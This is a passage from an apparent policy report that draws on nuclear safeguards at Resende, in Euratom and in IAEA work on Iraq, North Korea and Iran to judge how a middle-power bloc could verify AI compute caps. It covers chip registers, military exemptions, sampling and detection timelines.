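Brazil wanted to hide how the rotors turned. The compromise worked because the inspectors mainly needed to know where the gas went, and they could check that without seeing the rotors. The new casings would presumably also end the arguments about what to cover before each visit, since they would hide the bearings.

ABACC did much of the preparation. Its commission set up an advisory group on how to inspect the plant and approved the group's recommendations in April 2004. By July the secretariat had worked them into its plan and had already bought equipment. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) states that the negotiations with the IAEA were based from the start on the approach ABACC had approved. Despite ABACC's approval, the IAEA pressed for greater visual access.

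Some observers doubted that Brazil was protecting a trade secret. Iran Watch thought it more likely that the country was hiding where its centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert whom Germany wanted for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there were persistent rumours that the Resende machines copied a European design. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. The compromise left this question open, which was reasonable because the inspectors' job was to account for uranium. AI inspectors could face a similar problem if a company used commercial secrecy to hide chips it had bought in breach of export controls. If the bloc wanted its register to show where chips came from, it would have to write that into the agreement, because inspectors authorised only to count chips would have no right to ask.

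### Fuel for a submarine

At Resende, the uranium itself stayed under inspection. Brazil's planned submarine raises a harder problem, because its fuel may leave normal inspection for years.

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows special procedures for nuclear material that Argentina or Brazil uses to power a vehicle, including submarines and their prototype reactors. The state has to tell the IAEA and confirm that it will not use the material for explosives while the procedures apply. Article 14 of the standard agreement, which most other countries have signed, contains a similar provision under the heading "non-application of safeguards". In a working paper for the NPT's review conference, Brazil (2022) points out that its 1991 agreement with Argentina already treated naval propulsion as a peaceful use.

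Brazil opened the discussions in December 2021 and submitted a proposal the following May. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the IAEA then visited the sites and offered its own outline of measures to protect sensitive information. It also worked with ABACC and Brazil on a procedure for checking the design of the land-based prototype reactor during construction, which inspectors tried out in September 2024. A year later, Japan's representative told the IAEA's board that the technical discussions had accelerated. In May 2026, Brazil (2026) described regular consultations to develop the special procedures but mentioned no finished arrangement. Once finished, the arrangement will go to the board. The submarine is not due until 2038, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026), but the prototype will need fuel sooner.

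Someone could remove material while the special procedures apply. Brazil says the submarine will use low-enriched uranium, but a core with two tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent would still contain 100 kg of uranium-235, more than one significant quantity. Making a bomb from it would require much more enrichment, and both agencies inspect the plants that could enrich it further. But while the submarine is on patrol, inspectors cannot open its reactor to check that the fuel is still there.

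Much therefore depends on when the special procedures start and stop. Brazil's 2022 paper states that inspected plants will make the fuel and that ABACC will record the total quantity and composition of the material in naval use. The used fuel will go into a cooling pool and later into dry storage, and only then return to ordinary safeguards. It will contain plutonium by then, but the danger is limited because Brazil has no plant to separate the plutonium and says it has no plans for one. Still, the pool is on land, where inspectors could check it, so there seems little reason to wait for dry storage.

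Other countries are watching because they want similar exemptions. In September 2026, South Korea told the IAEA that it would begin consultations on safeguards for its own nuclear submarines, according to *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (The Korea Times, 2026). Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear submarines from Britain and the United States, has told the IAEA's board that it supports sending any arrangement with Brazil to the board for action. Countries with an interest in the exemption will therefore help judge it, but at least a body outside the region will see the terms. A compute inspectorate without an outside board would have to judge its own members' exemptions.

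### What Euratom cannot check in France

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty excludes material intended for defence from safeguards once it is being specially processed for that purpose, or once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The same article forbids inspectors to discriminate according to the material's intended use, so uranium in a civilian plant stays under inspection until the special processing begins, even if it is meant for defence.

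Euratom verifies France's civilian nuclear industry, including the power stations and the plutonium separation plant at La Hague, but not its nuclear weapons programme. Its inspectors can detect missing civilian material and check that uranium from a foreign supplier is used under the supplier's conditions. They cannot say how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium France has in total. They also could not verify a limit on the French arsenal, because the relevant material would be in the military programme.

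Euratom can tolerate this gap because France never promised the other members that it would not have a bomb. Brazil did make that promise, so other countries need to know that its submarine fuel has not been used in one. An exemption does more damage when the exempt activity could break the commitment. A military exemption would weaken a cap on training compute in this way, since military computers can train large models just as civilian ones can.

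### Secrets in a data centre

A large data centre may hold three kinds of secret at once. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most valuable to an AI company because anyone who copies them can run the model. Customers' data may include medical or financial records that the operator has a legal duty to protect. Some chips may also be doing military or intelligence work.

Inspectors do not need any of this to check a register. They could read the chips' serial numbers while the operator kept screens off and storage locked. Operators could also borrow the idea of the redesigned casings and order cabinets that show serial numbers and cables but give no access to data ports. Inspectors checking a cap also have to know roughly what the chips did. The Resende compromise is harder to copy in this case because the workload contains both the evidence and the secret. Managed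 access alone would not be enough, but researchers are working on technical ways to check a computation without revealing it.

Even summary figures can reveal a lot. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a series of them could show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Someone could also store the figures and analyse them later with better AI. Daley proposes a requirement called filterability: monitoring must separate the fact that inspectors need from everything else, and the inspected party must be able to verify what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether this can work against a hostile state.

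Daley also describes a feedback loop in which a party restricts access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave doubts, and others then demand more access. Something similar happened in Brazil in 2004, when the covers over the centrifuges made people more suspicious. The naval talks offer a way to slow this loop. The three parties tested a procedure on a real but unfinished reactor, before it had any fuel. AI inspectors could likewise rehearse at a data centre before its owner installs anything secret.

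### Exempting military compute

No published proposal appears to apply Article 13 or Article 84 to AI, so this comparison is an inference. Suppose a member of the bloc has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and accepts a cap of 10^26 FLOP for any one model. Its government assigns 30,000 of the chips to defence, and the agreement exempts defence computing completely. Those chips could reach the cap in about 97 days and do nearly four times that much computation in a year.

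The defence ministry could let a company train a model on the military cluster, and the company could then copy the weights to its civilian servers. Inspectors would truthfully report that the civilian cluster had never trained anything above the cap, and nothing done on the military cluster would have broken the agreement. Copying a model leaves no shortfall, whereas uranium taken from a submarine programme would be missing when the fuel comes back.

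Governments have previously exempted the activity that was hardest to inspect. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three. The treaty they signed that year exempted underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. The treaty did some good by moving their explosions out of the atmosphere, but it did not stop them from developing new weapons.

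A narrower exemption would keep military chips on the register and hide only what they are used for, much as ABACC will record the quantity and composition of naval fuel.

| | Blanket exemption | Counted exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | Leave the register | Stay on the register |
| Their task | Secret | Secret |
| What inspectors can establish | Nothing about the exempt chips | The most computing those chips could have done |
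| How a member could abuse it | Relabel a civilian cluster as military | Enlarge the exempt pool or run it for longer |

Counting the 30,000 chips would show inspectors that the chips could break the cap, but would not prevent it. The agreement could, however, limit the size of the exempt pool. About 7,900 of these chips would need a full year of continuous running to reach 10^26 FLOP. A limit at that level would make a secret breach slow while leaving a defence ministry plenty of computing for other purposes. The members would have to set the limit in operations per second, because newer chips perform more of them, and agree not to link their exempt pools.

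Armed forces may object even to having their chips counted, since the number shows how much computing a country could mobilise in a crisis. Brazil's navy has accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities, which Brazil describes as the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards, while France has kept its weapons material outside Euratom inspection since the beginning. Britain and France would probably want a similar exemption for their military computers, and if they got it, the other members would have little reason to accept a narrower one.

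### Regional inspectors or global ones

Brazil preferred to show its secrets to a regional agency, and ABACC's role as a buffer between the IAEA and the two countries depended on that preference. Brazil may have trusted ABACC partly because Argentina was not a direct competitor. Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu used gaseous diffusion, so Argentine inspectors had less use for Brazil's centrifuge design than people from the European or Japanese centrifuge industries would have had.

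In a middle-power AI bloc, engineers on loan might inspect their employer's competitor and learn how it links its chips or how often the chips fail. A global inspectorate could choose someone from a country with no competing company, but it would probably also employ Americans and Chinese, whose governments and companies have the most use for stolen weights. Many data centres in the bloc belong to American companies, which might not trust inspectors from either the bloc or a global inspectorate.

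Who should inspect a site probably depends on the kind of secret it holds. Allies such as Britain and Canada share intelligence, so they might let each other's cleared officials count military chips that they would not show to a global body. For commercial secrets, Euratom's career inspectors look like a better model than ABACC's borrowed ones, because they do not return to a competitor when the inspection ends. A bloc could employ permanent staff for commercial sites and bar them from joining an AI company for some years after leaving, while using officials from allied governments only at military sites. This would cost more than borrowing engineers, and the permanent staff would need regular training to keep up with the hardware.

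## Finding undeclared activity without great-power intelligence

Rules about what inspectors may see only matter at sites they know about. A government that wanted to break a compute commitment would probably put the chips at an undeclared site. The fourth premise is that a bloc of middle powers could find such sites without American or Chinese intelligence.

To verify its members' promises to one another, the bloc only needs to find hidden chips on their territory. Members can give inspectors a legal right to enter buildings, order electricity companies to hand over records, and protect employees who report their employers. People often confuse this task with finding hidden chips in states outside the bloc, where inspectors have none of these rights and depend on what they can photograph, buy or learn from someone who has left. A member that accepts a cap will still want to know what China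 and the United States are doing, but failing to find out would not make the bloc's findings about its own members less reliable.

### Who found the hidden programmes

The best-known nuclear cases resemble a regional agency's search within its own member states. Iraq, North Korea and Iran had all joined the NPT and had safeguards agreements with the IAEA, so inspectors had some legal access. They still needed outside help to find undeclared sites in all three countries.

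Before 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the inspected areas took up little more than a quarter of the site and that the IAEA had no hard information about the rest. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council authorised the IAEA to inspect suspected sites as well as known ones. The first team, in May 1991, found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment and signs of burned records, but no proof of a weapons programme. At another site, Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed that the plant had needed a huge supply of electricity, which did not fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there.

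The explanation came mostly from intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a defector revealed that Iraq had built electromagnetic machines to enrich uranium. American analysts had discounted this method as slow and inefficient. Experts who had used it in the American wartime bomb project then studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya, and the site's purpose became much clearer. In late June, a second team tracked the discs, which were magnets for the machines, to a military camp. While guards kept the team waiting at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Their colleagues caught up with it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

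Inspectors also wiped dust from surfaces at Iraqi sites. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) explains that some of the samples contained uranium so depleted that only the electromagnetic method could have produced it. Iraq admitted the programme in July. American intelligence deserves much of the credit for finding it, but had earlier dismissed the electromagnetic method. The inspectors had also noticed the unusual electricity supply before anyone could explain it to them.

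In North Korea, the IAEA's own work mattered more. The government declared in May 1992 that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. Hans Blix said in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the two did not match, which suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and had not declared all of it. Former IAEA officials interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* recall that the North Koreans allowed the sampling because they did not know how much the laboratories could learn from it.

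The IAEA could not determine from the analysis whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, or where the missing waste was. To look for the waste, it used information from a third party and satellite pictures, which then came from intelligence agencies. Two IAEA officials had visited one suspect building in September 1992, and their hosts told them it had a single storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping. At another site, someone had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, erased the road and planted trees. North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place, so the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council without confirming what was there.

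The public exposure of Iran's secret nuclear sites may have depended on state intelligence rather than open sources. An exiled opposition group revealed the sites at Natanz and Arak at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) cites a report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that the United States had already briefed the IAEA about Natanz. American analysts had spent about a year on the case, using reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* adds that it is "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence gave the exiles their evidence.

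In samples from Natanz, the inspectors then found particles of highly enriched uranium, which the exiles had not announced. They told Iran about the particles in June 2003, according to a report that August by the IAEA (2003). The IAEA later judged that most of the particles had probably arrived on imported centrifuge parts, so it turned its attention to Iran's foreign suppliers.

In all three countries, inspectors were good at showing that a government's account was false once they were inside the right building, but they usually needed someone else to tell them where to look. AI inspectors would have a harder time even inside the right building, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not, while enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later.

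### Testing other people's intelligence

In Iraq in 2003, the IAEA's main contribution was to reject bad intelligence. The American government argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its evidence included aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and documents about a uranium purchase from Niger. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as director general, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. His staff had compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger and found errors in officials' names and titles. ElBaradei also reported that the tubes were most likely for rockets and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led search that followed found no active nuclear weapons programme either.

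The IAEA was right about Iraq, but its finding did not stop the war. The case still shows the value of an inspectorate that can contradict a great power. Governments that doubted the American claims could cite an expert finding based on about three months of visits inside Iraq.

The IAEA could not have exposed the forgery without the documents, which the United States handed over only in February 2003. The previous year, ElBaradei had listed what inspectors in Iraq would need, including all the information available to states and freedom from outside interference. He wanted to receive intelligence without having to accept the conclusions that came with it. A middle-power agency could likewise act on an American tip and remain independent, as long as it had the staff and access to test the tip and could publish its disagreement. This would work well for a claim about a data centre in Canada,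 which inspectors could visit, but not for one about a data centre in China.

Taking help from intelligence agencies also carries risks. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons teams in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The UN commission that ran those teams also provided the IAEA's logistics, and when the commission pulled out in December 1998, the IAEA's inspectors had to leave too, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute. Relying on middle powers' own intelligence would not guarantee better information. Curveball, a defector who was a source for German intelligence, invented a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories that became part of the American case for war.

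### What ABACC and Euratom could find

Neither ABACC nor Euratom appears to have uncovered a secret weapons-related programme. This is weak evidence against them, because there may have been none to find. Argentina and Brazil had disclosed their secret enrichment work before ABACC existed, and most of Euratom's members have renounced nuclear weapons.

ABACC and Euratom differ more in their mandates than in their records. ABACC's common system covers all nuclear material in both countries, so hiding some would be a breach. But its inspectors work from declarations and have no equivalent of the Additional Protocol's wider rights to look elsewhere. Euratom's inspectors have access to any place connected with nuclear material, which could include an undeclared workshop. But they would first need a reason to suspect the workshop, and the Commission has no intelligence service to supply one. The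 Commission's warning to a Portuguese research campus came only after an IAEA visit found the missing material.

A compute agency could partly make up for its lack of great-power intelligence by visiting undeclared places at random. Suppose its members have 500 buildings with enough electricity for a sizeable cluster, and inspectors visit 50 of them at random each year. They would have a 10 percent chance of finding a cluster hidden in one building. If a cheat spread the chips over 20 buildings, each site would be harder to notice from outside, but the chance of finding at least one would rise to about 88 percent. Neither ABACC nor Euratom has a right of inspection quite like this, and no published proposal appears to derive one from them. The bloc would have to write it into its founding agreement, along with a duty on owners to let inspectors in.

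### What past treaties allowed

Researchers have begun to look for patterns in how earlier arms treaties handled monitoring. In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre brought about 60 people together for two days to work with its database of arms control agreements. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted inspectors into three kinds: the parties, a body created by the treaty, and an existing organisation to which the parties delegated the work.

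In bilateral treaties, 95 percent of the mechanisms were party-on-party, meaning that the states inspected each other directly. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every lorry that left. Institutions did the inspecting in 47.4 percent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties, against 4.9 percent in bilateral ones. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same 99 mechanisms, although it counts 31 agreements, and gives the party-on-party figure for bilateral treaties as 58 of 61. It also reports that institutions handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which a state requests when it suspects a breach.

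The dataset's most relevant finding for intelligence is that all seventeen of its clauses protecting national technical means, such as satellites, are in bilateral treaties. Ten forbid states to interfere with one another's satellites and similar tools, and seven ban concealment. However, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which had 22 signatories, also forbids interference and concealment. The dataset must therefore either omit that treaty or classify its clauses differently, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues go too far in concluding that similar protection in a multilateral AI treaty would be new. The 1990 treaty's wording is encouraging for a bloc because it protects "national or multinational technical means" and so allows for states that pool their satellites.

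Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, at eight to nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors. They do not give the two rates, which could be 45 and 5 percent or 9 and 1 percent. They recommend that an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use inspections to follow up anomalies. They also want some anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to request challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful friend. A middle-power bloc would have a similar problem if a small member had to accuse a large one it depended on for trade.

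Such counts describe how governments wrote treaties, not which arrangements caught cheats. One treaty can contribute several mechanisms, so the 99 are not independent cases. The treaties the team names as protecting national technical means were all between Washington and Moscow, which had the best satellites and little reason to trust anyone else's inspectors. *Trust but Quantify*, a project by Miars, Riley and colleagues from the same event, points out that verification tools also differ in how much access they give and what triggers them. A simple tally counts a permanent post at a factory gate and an occasional visit as one mechanism each. The percentages are least informative about the kind of exception that matters most to a bloc, such as ABACC, a shared agency in a bilateral arrangement.

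### Means a bloc could use itself

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes ratings of how well different methods would help countries find one another's AI chips. It measures clusters in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022.

| Method | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
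| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No rating |
| Electricity data | Very useful | No rating | No rating |

These are informed judgements, not test results, and they assume help from American and Chinese intelligence. According to the draft's notes, requiring the new inspectorate to build its own intelligence service, good enough to reassure states, would be unprecedented. A middle-power bloc would be attempting something closer to that, although on its own territory it could use legal powers instead of spying.

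Middle powers no longer depend entirely on the great powers for satellite images, as the IAEA did in 1992. European and Japanese government satellites take detailed pictures, and companies such as Airbus and Finland's ICEYE sell similar ones. But many of the other large suppliers are American, and in March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing. The bloc would do well to buy and store pictures routinely, because the hidden storey in North Korea was visible only in pictures taken during construction. Satellites can show a large new building with its own substation and cooling plant, in China as easily as in Canada, but not what the chips inside are computing, and they would probably miss a cluster installed in an existing warehouse.

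**Grid connections.** Inside the bloc, inspectors could ask electricity companies for a list of every large customer and compare it with the register. An unexplained load would be a clue, like the oversized power supply at Tarmiya. The draft treaty suggests visiting aluminium smelters, for example, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. Sites with their own generators would not appear in the companies' records. Outside the bloc, inspectors could see power lines but would not have access to billing records.

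Small sites are the main weakness of this method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. A 6-megawatt load would therefore not stand out. The amount of computing that chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing would need about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

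Customs and sales records can show that chips exist even when nobody knows where they are. Iraq's undeclared uranium is an encouraging precedent. The nearly 400 tonnes it admitted to in July 1991 included imports from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, so people in those countries knew about sales that the IAEA didn't know about. Krawec notes that states can now voluntarily report such trade to the IAEA. A bloc could require its members to report every sale of advanced chips, then ask each buyer to show where the chips are. The records would miss smuggled chips, and by the draft treaty's estimate, smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sellers outside the bloc would also have no duty to report.

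**Open-source tracking.** The IAEA updates its database of news, journal articles and other public material twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the results. Krawec rates a public version for AI as highly feasible because it wouldn't need any government's permission, but accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. It would work best on companies that advertise their clusters to investors. A secret military project would leave far less to collect, perhaps only job advertisements or a planning application.

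**Whistleblowers.** Building and running a data centre takes many people, from electricians to AI researchers, and any of them could report it. They are also among the few sources who might know what the chips are used for. Member states could protect them by law and let them report directly to the agency. People in outside states would take much greater risks, so the bloc would have to offer them somewhere to live. The United States has done this. A 1949 law allows it to admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. However, the agency could not count on anyone coming forward, and inspectors would have to check what whistleblowers said.

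Harack and colleagues similarly think that, without a rival's cooperation, satellites and intelligence can make it harder for the rival to leave a site out of a declaration, but can't reliably show the details of what its computers are doing. A bloc could therefore hope to find large clusters outside its own territory and estimate their size, but could seldom tell whether anyone had used them to train a model above a given threshold.

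Within the bloc, Britain and Canada already have capable intelligence services, but both work so closely with American ones that it would be hard to tell whose information they were passing on. France and Japan could contribute more intelligence that is clearly their own.

### Small clusters and rented chips

Two ways of breaking a cap would evade most of these methods. The first is to link many small clusters. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, which together match a single site with 100,000. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, one of the small sites would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, while all 20 together could do it in 29 days if linking them didn't slow the work. If linking made the work take 30 percent longer, they would need about 38 days, which would hardly deter a determined government. Developers have already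 trained large models across several data centres, although Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody knows how far the technique can be extended.

To catch this on its own territory, the bloc would have to set its registration threshold well below 5,000 chips and rely more on sales records and random visits than on satellites. It would then have to inspect more sites and inconvenience more owners. In a state outside the bloc, it would probably not find the individual sites.

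The second way is to rent chips abroad. A company in a member state could train a model in a data centre in the Gulf or the United States without importing a chip or using any extra electricity at home. Daley distinguishes the problem of detecting a secret cluster from that of accounting for and attributing a training run spread across several firms or countries. Each data centre might be declared and legal where it stands, but it is difficult to add up what one customer did in all of them.

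A register of sites would miss computing that a company rents abroad, so the commitment would have to cover companies as well as territory. The bloc could require any company based in a member state to declare the computing it buys anywhere in the world, much as Euratom requires companies to report directly to the Commission. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with the company's contracts and payment records, which would be in the member state even if the chips were abroad. Foreign cloud companies could confirm the figures, but would have to do so only if they wanted to do business in the bloc. A company could still rent the chips through an unfamiliar foreign subsidiary, which an accountant or an unhappy employee would be more likely to expose than satellite images would.

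## Counting chips and checking their use

Inspectors inside a declared data centre have to check whether its contents match its records, a problem that nuclear inspectors have worked on for decades. The fifth premise is that data centre inspectors could account for compute with a small enough margin of error. Nuclear methods suit a register of chips well, and chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium. A cap on training is harder to verify, because inspectors also have to establish what the chips did.

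### A ledger for chips

The main terms of nuclear accountancy have fairly close equivalents in a data centre.

| Nuclear safeguards | Data centre | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | AI chips | Each chip is a separate item with its own serial number |
| Material balance area, the zone covered by one account | A site, or one hall with controlled entrances | Data crosses the boundary as well as goods |
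| Physical inventory | A list of the hardware on site | Chips sit inside servers, so a full check means opening them |
| Records of receipts, shipments and losses | Records of deliveries, transfers and scrapped chips | Owners replace chips every few years |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident cabinets and remote monitoring | An intact seal shows that a chip stayed put, but not what it did |

The IAEA distinguishes material in item form, such as fuel assemblies, from material in bulk form, such as powder or gas. Records of bulk material rarely match measurements exactly. For items, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result should be investigated. Chips are items, so the operator of a data centre with 80,000 chips can in principle account for every one.

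Cheating is still possible, and the IAEA's list of ways to hide missing material applies quite well to chips. A nuclear operator might borrow material from another facility during an inspection. A data centre operator could similarly truck in servers from another site, unless inspectors visited related sites on the same day or sealed what they had counted. A nuclear operator might also replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. A data centre operator could put a new chip's label on an old chip, but inspectors could expose this by running a short calculation on the chip and timing it.

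False write-offs may be the easiest method. If 5 percent of 80,000 chips failed each year, the owner could write off 4,000 a year, some of which might still work. The IAEA ends safeguards on used-up or discarded nuclear material only after determining that it has been consumed, is too diluted to use or is practically irrecoverable. A compute inspectorate could likewise keep every chip on the register until someone had watched its destruction. This would prevent owners from writing off chips that were still on the premises, as the Portuguese research campus did with nuclear material.

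The most detailed comparison with IAEA practice is by Krawec, who matched 24 of the agency's verification tools with possible versions for compute and for model development. Krawec assessed how hard each would be technically, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start. Three of the tools show the range:

- A public database of open-source information rates high.
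- Voluntary reporting rates medium. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of compute use or known cases of misuse. But they could also stop whenever they liked.
- A mandatory hardware inventory rates low, for want of an authority that could demand it. It would list a data centre's chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems.

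If a bloc supplied that authority on its own territory, data-centre owners could report voluntarily at first, trying out the forms before a law made them compulsory. The IAEA has a similar voluntary scheme, which lets states report monthly or quarterly on matters they would otherwise report once a year or not at all.

### How many servers to check

Inspectors rarely need to check everything. Suppose that a site declares *N* servers but *d* of them are missing, and inspectors pick *n* from the list at random. Each missing server has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so all of them escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a risk β of missing the problem, they need

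n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

*Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the IAEA's formula for items that are missing or almost empty. In that paper, *d* is the number of items someone would have to take to obtain one significant quantity. The formula dates from the early 1990s, when inspectors did the calculation on pocket calculators. It slightly overstates the sample size needed, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the exact answer is never more than three items lower in the cases that matter for safeguards.

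For a site with 10,000 servers of eight chips each, and a 5 percent risk of a miss, the formula gives these sample sizes. The last column assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| Servers missing | Chips missing | Servers to check | Time for the missing chips to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,000 | about 60 | 2 years |
| 50 | 400 | about 580 | 20 years |
| 5 | 40 | about 4,500 | 200 years |

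The sample of 60 servers looks sufficient for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Checking 580 would take nearly ten times as long, and would catch a theft so small that the stolen chips would need decades to reach the cap. Keeping a strict register might justify the larger sample, but the inspectorate would have to decide what purpose the extra precision would serve.

Spreading the theft over many sites does little to hide it if inspectors check the same share of servers at each, because the chance of detection depends on that share and the total number missing. If they check 0.6 percent of the servers at each of ten such sites, someone who takes 50 from each is about as likely to be caught as someone who takes 500 from one. This holds only if the agency responds to a single missing server at any site by inspecting all the sites more closely. A regional agency is more likely to do this than ten national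 regulators, each of which would probably treat one missing server as a clerical error.

A subtler cheater could take one chip from each of 4,000 servers and leave the servers in place. The IAEA has a similar problem with partly emptied containers, and it uses more precise measurements on a separate sample to detect them. With 4,000 affected servers, a sample of eight would probably include at least one, but inspectors would have to open each sampled server or test all of its chips. A sensible plan would therefore combine a quick check of many servers with a thorough examination of a few.

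The IAEA also accepts a higher risk of missing a violation in states it considers more credible. A new bloc might do better to set the same risk level for every member, at least at first, since its members would otherwise have to judge one another's credibility.

### How much warning a count gives

A correct count can still come too late. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb if it had everything else ready. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, and pure compounds of either would take one to three weeks. Spent fuel would take one to three months, and uranium that still needed enriching would take three to twelve months.

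These estimates helped the agency set deadlines for detecting a diversion. In an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary, quoted by Cochran (2005) in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the deadlines were one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside spent fuel, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for uranium that needed enriching.

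For compute, the equivalent is the time a cluster needs to reach the cap. At the same assumed speed per chip, the times are:

| Chips | To 10^25 FLOP | To 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need checking about as often as a plutonium store. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it would be more like a stock of low-enriched uranium, but yearly visits would be too infrequent, because a company that started training the day after one visit would finish about 75 days before the next. Visits every four months would leave time to react. No practical schedule of visits would leave enough time for a cluster of 100,000 chips, so inspectors would need equipment that reports continuously.

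Cochran thinks the nuclear deadlines were too generous. The IAEA's estimate of seven to ten days to turn metal into bomb parts seems realistic to him, since Los Alamos apparently made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the deadline for detecting a diversion was a month, and he argues that even a month would leave diplomats too little time to stop a state. The agency also inspected less often than its own deadlines required, because it lacked money and its members resisted. A compute inspectorate should expect the same pressures, and should count the time governments need to respond as part of the warning time.

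A training run that will end at 2 × 10^26 FLOP is legal until it passes 10^26, and until then it looks the same as a smaller run. Inspectors could watch the first half and have nothing to report, a problem with no real nuclear equivalent. Developers would have to declare the planned size of each large run in advance, so that inspectors could object when a run exceeded it.

### What a count leaves out

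Someone who wants a bomb has to take uranium out of a power station's fuel supply and process it further, whereas a chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without leaving its rack or disturbing a seal or serial number. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell these uses apart by power consumption alone if a well-resourced state were trying to fool them. They think it might be feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each job normally looks like.

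The amount of compute that matters also falls over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If they halved the requirement every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and 10,000 chips could train it in 72 days instead of 290. The IAEA has not had to keep lowering its plutonium threshold, because plutonium does not become more explosive with time. But the bloc would have to lower its compute cap regularly, and each reduction would bring smaller clusters, and therefore more sites, into the inspection plan.

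Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve rapidly and that developers can split a training run between distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If the second assumption holds, a company could do 4 × 10^25 FLOP in each of three countries, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, without exceeding half the cap in any of them.

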